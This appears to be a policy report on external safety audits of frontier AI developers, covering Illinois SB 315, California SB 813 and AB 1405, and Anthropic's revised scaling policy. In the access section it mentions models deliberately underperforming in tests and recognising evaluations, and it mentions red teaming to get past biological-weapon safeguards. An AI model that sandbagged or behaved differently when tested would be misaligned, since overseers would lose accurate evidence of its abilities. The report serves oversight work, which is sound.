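# External safety audits of AI developers: the laws that require them, who can do them, how they are done and what they cost

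## What an external AI safety audit is, and why published principles are not enough

An external AI safety audit is an examination of an AI developer, or of one of its systems, by an organisation that the developer does not control. The auditor compares evidence with criteria fixed in advance and signs a conclusion that other people can rely on. The main candidates are frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

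Since 2023 these companies have largely set their own rules in safety frameworks, documents that describe how a developer will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research group GovAI, counts eleven other companies that followed. California, New York and the European Union then began to require developers to publish such documents. Publishing a framework does not subject a developer to an external check, and in 2026 lawmakers started to seek such checks too. Illinois has adopted the first law that requires yearly audits of frontier developers. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), covers other state laws, federal bills, executive actions and industry proposals.

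### Evaluation, audit, certification, accreditation

Bogen (2025) complains in *Assessing AI* that people in the field often use these words interchangeably. The example of a household smoke alarm illustrates the differences between them.

A standards body first writes down what a smoke alarm must do. In the United States, that standard is UL 217, which describes the kinds of fire an alarm has to detect. In an evaluation, a laboratory exposes sample alarms to smoke and records when they sound. In an audit, an inspector visits the factory, reads the production records and checks that the alarms coming off the line match the samples. If the results are good, the certifier issues a certificate and the manufacturer may print the certifier's mark on the box. Certification is this formal finding, by a qualified outsider, that a product meets a set standard. An accreditation body checks the certifier,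 usually against ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for organisations that certify products. Accreditation is its official recognition that the certifier is competent and independent. The mark lets a shopper rely on the standard, the accredited certifier and the certificate without knowing how smoke alarms are tested.

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, for instance whether it gives a novice real help with a biological weapon. An audit is much broader. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the fullest proposal so far, describes it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to check whether its statements are accurate or whether it meets the applicable standards.

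Most of the chain of checks behind a smoke alarm is weak or missing for frontier AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes work on AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme for frontier auditors, overseen by an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. AI systems are also less stable than smoke alarms. Developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them, so an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

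Buck's *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* separates the work of producing facts (testing a model, trying to break into a company's network) from that of judging existing evidence. The two require different skills, and Buck doubts that one organisation needs to do both, since the company will supply most of the facts that matter to an overall judgement of risk. Some outside work involves no verdict. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, lists lending a developer extra expertise or staff during busy periods of testing as one function of outside assessors. That may well make a model safer, but it gives the public no independent conclusion.

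### Three meanings of "adversarial"

Calls for "adversarial" audits can mean different things, but often they mean an attack on the system. This is usually called red teaming, which Bogen defines as adversarial testing that tries to draw out problematic outputs or vulnerabilities. Red teaming to find unforeseen harms needs a broad mix of testers who are free to choose what they try, while red teaming to test a particular safeguard needs specialists who know the behaviour they are trying to provoke.

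An auditor can also challenge the company's account of itself, for example by asking for the logs when the company offers a summary. Brundage and colleagues base their proposed assurance levels on this idea. The auditor takes less on trust at each higher level, and at the highest can rule out serious deception as well as honest error.

"External" can also describe an auditor's interests. An auditor whose income or next job depends on the company has a reason to judge it leniently, even if its staff test the model aggressively. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July edition of its safety framework, commits the company to avoiding reviewers whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on working with Anthropic and similar companies. It also excludes reviewers with a financial interest in Anthropic, or with family, romantic or household ties to anyone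 there.

There is disagreement over whether rules of this sort are enough. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has written its own conditions for independent evaluation. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that these conditions do not cover recent employment, past consulting or pending job offers. They also cannot remove the motive to please a developer in the hope of being invited back. In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman traces shared donors and staff who moved between the evaluators and the industry, including the head of one member organisation, who once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. Such ties establish a motive, but separate proof would be needed to show that an evaluator softened a finding.

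These qualities do not always occur together. A company's own red team attacks the model, but the company pays its members. An outsider with no stake may accept every document the company provides without question. A fully adversarial audit both attacks the system and questions the company's account, and an auditor whose interests are separate from the company's is more likely to do both.

### What the auditor gets to see

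With black-box access, the auditor sends the model questions and reads the answers, much as a customer does. One clear success proves that a model can do something, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it cannot, because the auditor may have asked badly or the model may have deliberately performed below its ability. Brundage and colleagues expect such deliberate underperformance to become more likely as systems improve. Testing the public product also does not cover models that a company uses only internally.

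White-box access lets an auditor examine a model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its behaviour, and the activity inside the model as it computes an answer. The auditor can then look for signs that the model recognises when it is being tested, or retrain a copy to see whether this reveals a hidden ability.

Neither kind of access can establish how the company behaves. If a developer says it held back a release until a safeguard worked, an auditor cannot confirm this by questioning the model, because the claim is about what people decided and when. The auditor needs staff interviews, records of who approved what, and information about training and the use of computing power. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an assessor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole organisation. Brookings' *In AI evaluation,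 access is not evidence* (2026) makes the point that even extensive access does not guarantee a sound conclusion.

### Why publication cannot settle the matter

The argument for outside checks starts with the fact that the public sees only some of the tests a developer has run. Developers rarely publish the precise conditions of a test, and readers cannot tell whether the company softened or left out bad results.

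The developer also gains from a good result. A finding that a model is safe allows a release, and a finding that it is dangerous brings delay and expense. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's framework, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". The pressure arose because the earlier framework would have obliged the company to slow down or stop after an unwelcome finding. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but an outsider has no way to check that. Outsiders therefore have less reason to rely on a company's own assessment when its rules attach heavier consequences to a bad result.

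Developers can't publish all the evidence about their models' safety, because much of it has to stay confidential. Training methods are trade secrets, and a detailed account of how a model could help build a chemical weapon would be useful to someone who wanted to build one. Anthropic cites legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as grounds for redacting parts of its risk reports. These grounds are reasonable, but a company could also use them to hide something, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference.

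The remaining option is to show the evidence to someone who does not profit from the answer, and to publish that person's conclusion. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult, because the conclusion rests on facts that the report does not state. The public then has to trust the auditor instead of the developer, so the auditor's access and interests matter a great deal.

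Brundage and colleagues cite some evidence that outside testing works: pre-release tests by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems that developers then fixed. Because both are government bodies, this evidence supports outside evaluation more directly than it supports private auditing. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors because they doubt that governments alone have the necessary expertise, capacity and speed. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that already assess AI companies or could expect to, so they have a stake in the question. Their case for wide participation is harder to discount, because if only careful companies undergo audits, those companies bear the cost while the public remains exposed to risks from the others.

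### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Many readers took part of Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy as a promise to stop training. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the passage, which said the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of stronger models if they outpace the company's ability to follow its safety procedures. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped the unilateral commitment.

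Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the company's main reason. If one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that the thresholds had turned out to be blurry. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. It also said that governments had moved slowly and that some of the safeguards foreseen for later models looked impossible for a single company. One such safeguard is security against the most capable state attackers, which the research organisation RAND describes as "currently not possible".

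Anthropic kept its existing protections and added a public roadmap of safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments, and a risk report every three to six months. Its duty to delay now applies only if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic has yet to match them. The company writes that it "would strongly consider" a pause in other cases.

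The old pledge was less binding than it seemed. Williams and Freund point to an escape clause that let Anthropic loosen its safeguards if a rival was pressing ahead without equivalent ones. The clause was at first for an "extreme emergency" and was later broadened. Karnofsky concedes that readers could easily take the policy as binding, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post says Anthropic employees told them more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but warmed to it, because they think admitting a constraint is better than keeping a promise nobody will honour. They still conclude that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

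Even if Anthropic is right on every point, the example shows that a company can change its own published principles. Under version 3.4 of the policy, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is part of Anthropic's own governance. The company revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Some changes tightened it, such as one in April that let the trust request an outside review of a risk report. Others loosened it, such as one in July that required Anthropic to show fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. Outside review is compulsory if the trust requests it, though that review may stay private, or if a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. In both cases, people within Anthropic's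 governance decide whether a review is required.

An audit against Anthropic's own policy would not have stopped the company from dropping its pledge to pause. An auditor on 23 February would have checked compliance with that pledge, an auditor two days later would have used a policy that no longer contained it, and Anthropic could have passed both audits. External audits therefore need criteria that the developer cannot rewrite. Anthropic comes close to this view in its policy, which concludes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate.

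### The risk of false confidence

The main objection to audits is that a bad one may be worse than none. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly built assessment system could miss the most important risks, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help companies show in court that they took reasonable care, but a shallow audit could help a company that took very little care make the same case.

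This is a serious worry because, according to CDT, it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to measure. Anthropic's trouble with its biology tests is an example. If the developer's own experts cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, an auditor who reads their files often won't be able to either. Huo (2026) reported for NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators while doubts remained about both the science and the evaluators' independence.

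To deserve confidence, an audit would have to use criteria set by someone other than the company, and the auditor would have to be free to choose its own tests. The auditor would claim only what its access could support, so one that had only questioned a model could not vouch for the company. The report would state its assurance level, meaning how much confidence the conclusion deserves given what the auditor saw and what it took on trust. It would also state the conditions under which its findings expire. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them fail, for example after a major change to the model.

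Keeping auditors independent would also require rules. Brundage and colleagues ask for disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard contract terms that stop a company from shopping for a lenient auditor. They don't say who should pay, but they call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. The company should be able to correct factual errors in a draft but have no control over the conclusion. The cost of an audit rises with the level of assurance.

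Assessors face a harder problem when a company refuses to show them something. Buck points out that if the assessor makes its best guess, a company with something to hide does better by hiding it, but if the assessor marks the company down for silence, the score is no longer an honest estimate of risk. The rating project AI Lab Watch scored Google poorly on security because it had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind found the ratings less credible as a result. AI auditors could instead do what financial auditors do when they cannot get enough evidence, which is to decline to give an opinion and explain why in the signed report. This would make the refusal public without requiring the auditor to guess.

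## Illinois: the first law to require yearly audits of frontier developers

### Audit clauses in earlier bills

American lawmakers tried several times to require audits of frontier developers before Illinois succeeded. In 2024 the California Legislature passed *SB 1047*, which would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2026. The auditor would have checked compliance with duties written into the bill, which the developer could not change. The bill was stricter than those that followed because it would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

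A year later, California lawmakers tried again with SB 53, which had softer audit criteria. A July 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes yearly audits of whether developers had followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Lawmakers removed the audit section in September, according to Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53*, which adds that technology companies had fought such clauses before as too burdensome. Newsom then signed the bill.

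New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also lost an audit clause. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the loss to months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry. California and New York ended up with very similar laws that require the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer uses outside assessors, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that this is only a policy the company describes for itself.

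### How SB 315 passed

Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI and Anthropic were backing rival bills in Illinois. OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would have limited developers' liability for catastrophes. Anthropic opposed that bill and supported SB 3261, which would have required public safety plans and made developers liable for certain harms to children. According to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, later called its blanket support for SB 3444 an oversight and said OpenAI had never supported the bill's limits on liability.

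Both companies then endorsed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Its sponsors announced it on 13 May, and a Senate amendment replaced the text of an existing bill with the new text, according to Digital Policy Alert. An earlier Illinois bill by Representative Daniel Didech, who also sponsored SB 315 in the House, had already included an audit clause.

The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, told a committee that nothing in the original audit clause would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Schweikert's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (2026) reports that later amendments set qualifications for auditors, specified what an audit must contain, added protection for confidential information and moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028. The amendments drew on requests from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency and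 Secure AI, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation.

The Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it on 27 May by 110 to 0. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. He blamed Congress and the president for failing to pass a similar law and said many of them were captive to special interests, the Daily Herald reported. President Trump had earlier threatened in an executive order to sue states over their AI laws. In mid-June, Fortune (2026) found no sign that the White House had done so.

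### Who wanted the audits and who did not

OpenAI supported the law partly because it wants uniform rules. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, calls the company's strategy "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws until these amount to a national standard that Congress can adopt. Lehane counts independent audits among the core elements of that standard but wants states to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts, so OpenAI supports only a limited audit at state level. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, argued in *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI*, an opinion article for the Daily Herald, that Illinois would no longer have to take a company's word that it had complied.

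Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, said that enforceable accountability matters more as models grow more powerful. The company wants more than Illinois requires, and the California committee's July analysis, *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), describes how it reached that position. In 2024 Anthropic expected outside testing to become law eventually but thought it was too early to set the standards. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking for mandatory tests by qualified outsiders and for power to block models that fail.

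The trade associations opposed the audit clause more strongly than the rest of the bill. Bos (2026), in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, asked Pritzker on behalf of NetChoice to veto the bill or at least strike the audit clause. Her letter describes companies hiring "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards". The Consumer Technology Association (2026) also said there were too few auditors and no agreed standards. CCIA, in *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), proposed that Illinois first study whether a workable verification system exists, as Virginia had decided to do.

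Didech disputed this in Schweikert's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (2026), saying lawmakers looked into the market and found a growing group of small specialist firms, along with large accounting firms that could do the work. The NYU Stern Center adds that auditors have eighteen months to prepare between the law's signing and the first audits, and that the requirement will create a market for them. That seems plausible, since a firm has little reason to train frontier AI auditors before anyone has to hire them, but the auditors who are ready by the deadline may not be good. Latham & Watkins expect the pool to be small at first, because financial auditors may not know AI safety and AI safety researchers may never have done a formal audit.

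Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, objected that start-ups with few or no lawyers would bear the expense. The $500 million revenue threshold addresses most of this objection for now, although Kudon predicts that this amount will soon look small in the AI industry.

### Which developers the Act covers, and from when

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier developer as one that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing a million billion operations a second, would take nearly four months to perform that many. A *large* frontier developer must also have had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a small laboratory inside a rich corporation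 can count as large. Only large frontier developers have to write a framework and hire an auditor.

The count of operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, meaning further training that adapts a finished model. Kudon fears that the law could therefore cover companies that only build on someone else's open model. The wording leaves some room for that reading. If it is right, a bank with billions in revenue could become a large frontier developer by fine-tuning a big enough open model, which the legislature probably did not intend.

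The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. For example, if a company already trains frontier models and its revenue first passes $500 million in 2028, it qualifies on 1 January 2029, because the threshold applies to the previous calendar year's revenue. Its audit duty then begins that April.

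The duty to follow a published framework under Illinois law also begins on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who starts work that month will have almost no record of compliance with that duty to examine. Evidence of developers' earlier practice should exist, because California has required the same companies to follow published frameworks since January 2026, but the Illinois Act does not specify which period the audit must cover or set a deadline for finishing the report. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that developers run a trial audit before the duty begins.

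### The auditor's independence, competence and access

The developer chooses and pays its own auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. These rules prevent an auditor from owning shares in the company or earning a bonus for a clean report, but they do not stop one from softening a finding in the hope of being rehired. The Act does not require developers to change auditors periodically, and it sets no waiting period for staff who move between auditor and developer. It also does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor that sells the developer consulting services would be disqualified. The audit report must disclose any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on it.

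The competence test would probably now exclude Curran's neighbour. An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could meet the experience requirement by bringing in specialists. No state body licenses auditors or approves the choice, so the developer is the first to judge whether its auditor is competent.

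The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. But the developer may impose security rules to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials.

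Such restrictions are understandable when the documents describe how to get a model to help with a biological weapon, but they also make an audit harder to check. Financial auditors normally have to keep working papers detailed enough for another experienced auditor to follow what they did and why. An AI auditor who could take only limited notes might be unable to do that, and a second auditor could not easily tell whether the examination was careful. The legislature evidently expected auditors to keep some notes, because it exempted any work papers that reach the state from public records requests. What an auditor can record will depend largely on the contract, and a good auditor would refuse terms that prevented it from recording the basis for its conclusions.

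### The report, the redactions and the fines

The auditor's report has seven required parts:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the requirements
- any material deviations, with an explanation of each and recommendations for improving compliance
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has named senior people to carry out its commitments and given them enough authority
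- a list of the people who worked on the audit
- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have
- the method of the audit and the kind of information the auditor reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

Lawyers differ on which requirements the audit covers. Levi and colleagues describe an audit of compliance with the whole Act. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) limits it to Section 10, the section on frameworks. The text supports this narrower reading, because the audit clause is in Section 10 and refers to the requirements of "this Section". Section 10 also requires reports with new models and regular summaries to the state about the risks of models in internal use, and it bans misleading statements. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours and the protections for whistleblowers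 are outside Section 10. An auditor could therefore find that a developer complied without checking whether it had concealed an incident from the state, unless the developer's framework promised to report incidents.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws. It must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

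DLA Piper finds no provision that gives a state body an explicit right to see the full audit report. If officials ask for access, the Act entitles them to a version "with redactions". Another clause exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so the legislature seems to have thought that officials might obtain one, perhaps in a lawsuit. Without the full report, the attorney general may have to decide whether to sue a company based on a version that the company has redacted.

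The attorney general can sue for civil penalties of up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have an audit, publishing a non-compliant document, making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk and failing to follow the developer's own framework. An unfavorable audit is not itself a violation, and it does not oblige the developer to fix anything or withdraw a model. However, Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that audit reports may point regulators to a company's weaknesses and become evidence against it in court. A company that takes this warning seriously will want the auditor, which it hires, to word the report cautiously.

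A developer may comply with Illinois law by following a federal law or guidance document that the state agency has designated as equivalent, but only if the federal rules also require independent audits at least substantially as strict as those Illinois requires.

### How adversarial the audit is

The Act does not plainly require the auditor to attack a model. An auditor could comply with the text by reading documents and test results, interviewing staff and checking dates, without querying the model. The auditor could argue that it needs access to the model to do its job properly, but the Act gives it a right of access to "materials", and a developer might dispute whether that includes the model. Cooley expects audits to verify that safeguards work. The NYU Stern Center describes the duty as relatively modest, a check on whether the developer followed its framework, not on whether its safeguards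 are adequate. The text is closer to the NYU Stern Center's description. Amodei's proposal would go much further by having outsiders test models directly for dangerous abilities.

The Act gives an auditor more scope to challenge what the company says about itself. The auditor can see the documents behind the public summaries and must assess whether the managers responsible for safety have real authority. The auditor can also examine how the company handles models it uses only internally, because the framework has to cover them.

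The ban on misleading statements may prove to be the most useful part of the Act for auditors. It forbids a developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Because the ban is in Section 10, an auditor has grounds to ask for evidence when a developer says a model poses little such risk, and perhaps to test the model if the evidence looks weak. But the ban does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so an auditor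 might disagree with the company's judgement and still find no breach.

A more basic limit is that the developer writes the framework it is audited against. Section 10 lists ten topics the framework must address, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, applies safeguards and protects its unreleased models from theft. The developer must describe its approach to each topic, but the Act sets no minimum standard for that approach. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes the same criticism of the California law on which Illinois modelled its own. The group argues that under SB 53 a company could write that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. An Illinois auditor might reply that such a document does not describe an approach at all, but no court has yet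 decided how much is required.

A developer can also drop a promise from its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause would have been lawful under this rule, since the company published both the new policy and its reasons. In a year with such a change, the auditor would have to work out which version was in force on each date and whether the company broke the promise before removing it, because removing a promise doesn't excuse an earlier breach.

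### What "generally accepted auditing standards" can mean

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" is a technical term for the rules on how to plan an audit, gather enough evidence, keep records and report a conclusion. Someone who audits a bank also needs a separate set of rules, generally accepted accounting principles, which determines what a correct set of accounts looks like.

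Frontier AI mostly lacks agreed standards for how safe a model has to be and which tests would prove it, but auditors can borrow much of their method from other fields. Accountants have attestation standards for examining things other than financial statements, such as whether a company has complied with a contract or a law, and they already use them to report on how well technology firms protect their customers' data. An auditor could use the same standards to check whether an AI developer did what it promised. Bos does not separate safety standards from standards for how to audit when she argues that companies cannot comply with auditing standards that do not yet exist.

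The phrase could also mean whatever practices competent AI auditors come to share. The words "best practices" support this reading, which would allow techniques that accountants do not have, such as testing whether a model behaves differently when it detects an evaluation. It would also let the first few auditors largely set the standard by which others later judge their work. Their clients would be the companies under audit, so a low standard could become accepted simply because everybody used it.

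The Act does not assign any agency to choose between these readings. The NYU Stern Center suggests that the emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves. Without such guidance, the question may remain open until the attorney general sues a developer over a poor audit and a judge decides it.

Attestation standards also require the criteria for an examination to be relevant, objective, measurable and complete. If the criteria are so vague that two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions from the same facts, neither conclusion is reliable. In Illinois the developer's framework supplies many of the criteria, so the value of the audit depends on how the company words its promises.

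### A vague promise and a precise one

The NYU Stern Center quotes the line "we may also solicit external expert input" from a developer's published framework. If the developer releases four models in a year and consults nobody, an auditor will find no records of outside advice, but the developer will still have kept its word because "may" made consultation optional. The auditor can report no deviation, which a reader of the summary could easily take as good news. A conscientious auditor would add that no conduct could have broken the promise. The Act does not clearly require this addition, since the recommendations an audit must include are about how to comply better, not how to make stronger commitments.

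Suppose the framework instead contained this invented promise: "Before we release a new frontier model, an outside team will spend at least 200 hours trying to get past its safeguards against helping to build biological weapons. We will not release the model until we have blocked every method that worked and our head of safety has signed the results."

An auditor can check every part of that. It would list the year's releases from the company's deployment logs, in case the public announcements left one out. For each release, it would ask for the outside team's contract, time records and findings, and for evidence that the company had blocked the successful methods and tested the model again. It would then compare the date of the signature with the date of release.

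If the records for three of the models are in order, but the team spent only 140 hours on the fourth and the head of safety signed two days after its release, the auditor would report both deviations and the company's explanation for them. The Act does not define "substantially complied", so auditors could disagree about whether the company had met that standard. One might find that it had because three of the four releases met every condition, while another might find that it had not because the late signature was the step meant to hold back an unsafe model. The Act also does not make the auditor's finding binding on the attorney general, who could seek a penalty for the broken promise even after a finding of substantial compliance.

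Even if all four releases had met the conditions, the auditor could have established only that the company had done what it promised, which is useful to know if the promise was sensible. The auditor could not have concluded that the models were safe, because the outside team might have lacked the right skills or 200 hours might have been far too few.

The two examples also show a perverse incentive to make vague promises. The company with the precise promise risks a fine and an embarrassing finding, even though its models have had much more testing than those of the company with the vague promise, which risks neither. A lawyer concerned only with liability would advise every developer to replace "will" with "may". A company that has already published firm commitments would have to justify that change in public, which is awkward, but a newcomer can start with weak ones. The NYU Stern Center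 wants other states to set substantive standards for what counts as an adequate framework, which would limit how far a developer could weaken its promises to pass its audit.

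## California and Congress: licensing the auditors

The Illinois law leaves a developer to judge whether its own auditor is competent, while California has started by regulating the auditors. On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813, under which a state agency will select "independent verification organisations" (IVOs), and AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Newsom also called for national rules. Two members of the House of Representatives had already published a long draft in June and a shorter bill in July, which would require the largest developers to submit to federally licensed verifiers.

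### SB 813: verifiers chosen by the state

State Senator Jerry McNerney wrote SB 813, and the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, as the bill's source. According to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version would have let the attorney general designate private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI models and decertify those that fell short. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Legislators dropped the certificates and the presumption, and moved the job of choosing verifiers first to a proposed commission and then to the state's existing Government Operations Agency.

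The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, lets individuals, partnerships, companies, universities and non-profits apply to become IVOs. An applicant must document its qualifications and describe the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use. The agency must write the selection criteria and at least consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies "reasonable market rates", but its fee may not depend on the result.

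The Act requires an IVO to be an "AI auditor", which it defines as someone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with state law. But under a later clause, an IVO need not conduct such audits. That clause probably exists so that a research group that only tests models can qualify.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. These must take account of failure to follow standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping, lapses in cybersecurity and any conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. Cybersecurity matters because an IVO may hold a detailed description of a developer's weak points.

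The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the rules, so there may be no IVOs before then. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework", and the Act states that no developer has to use an IVO.

The legal benefit of using one is small. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit of the system to a standard identified under the Act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A careful developer could probably show a court its audit without this clause. The clause also covers unfavourable audits, so a plaintiff could cite one.

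An IVO must report to the agency and the Legislature every year, but only on its own methods, funding and governance. It doesn't have to reveal what it found at any company, so Californians will learn very little about the AI models from these reports.

### AB 1405: a register that auditors must join

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, makes registration compulsory for auditors (text in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The Government Operations Agency must open the register by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

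California's SB 53 requires no audit, but a firm that a developer hires to check its compliance with the law would apparently have to register, while one that only tests a model for dangerous abilities would apparently not. "State law" most naturally means California's, so an auditor who examines a San Francisco company only for the Illinois audit may not have to register either.

To register, an auditor supplies contact details, a list of the California laws it audits under, any certifications it holds, a description of up to 500 words and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must name the standards the auditor applies and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency does not test competence before issuing a registration number, and the website must state that registration is not an endorsement. However, registered auditors must make sure that each audit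 team collectively has the skills for the job.

The conflict-of-interest rules are more precise than those in SB 813 or the Illinois law. An auditor may not have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, and it may not audit its own work. A company that designed a developer's risk controls, for example, could not audit them. An auditor also may not assign anyone who worked for the client on the matter under audit during the previous 12 months.

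The rule about taking a job with the client is weaker. An earlier version barred an auditor from accepting one for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars individuals from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so somebody could sign a favourable report and start discussing a job with the company as soon as the audit ends.

Licensed accountants satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's existing standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. This gives large accounting firms an advantage, since they already have the compliance departments that a small group of AI specialists would have to build.

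An auditor that commits any violation can be removed from the register and referred to the attorney general, after written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. The agency may investigate complaints, and the law protects auditors' employees who report misconduct. An auditor must give its client a signed report that lists the gaps in its evidence, and must keep the supporting documents for ten years. The law does not require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state, and it gives developers no protection in court.

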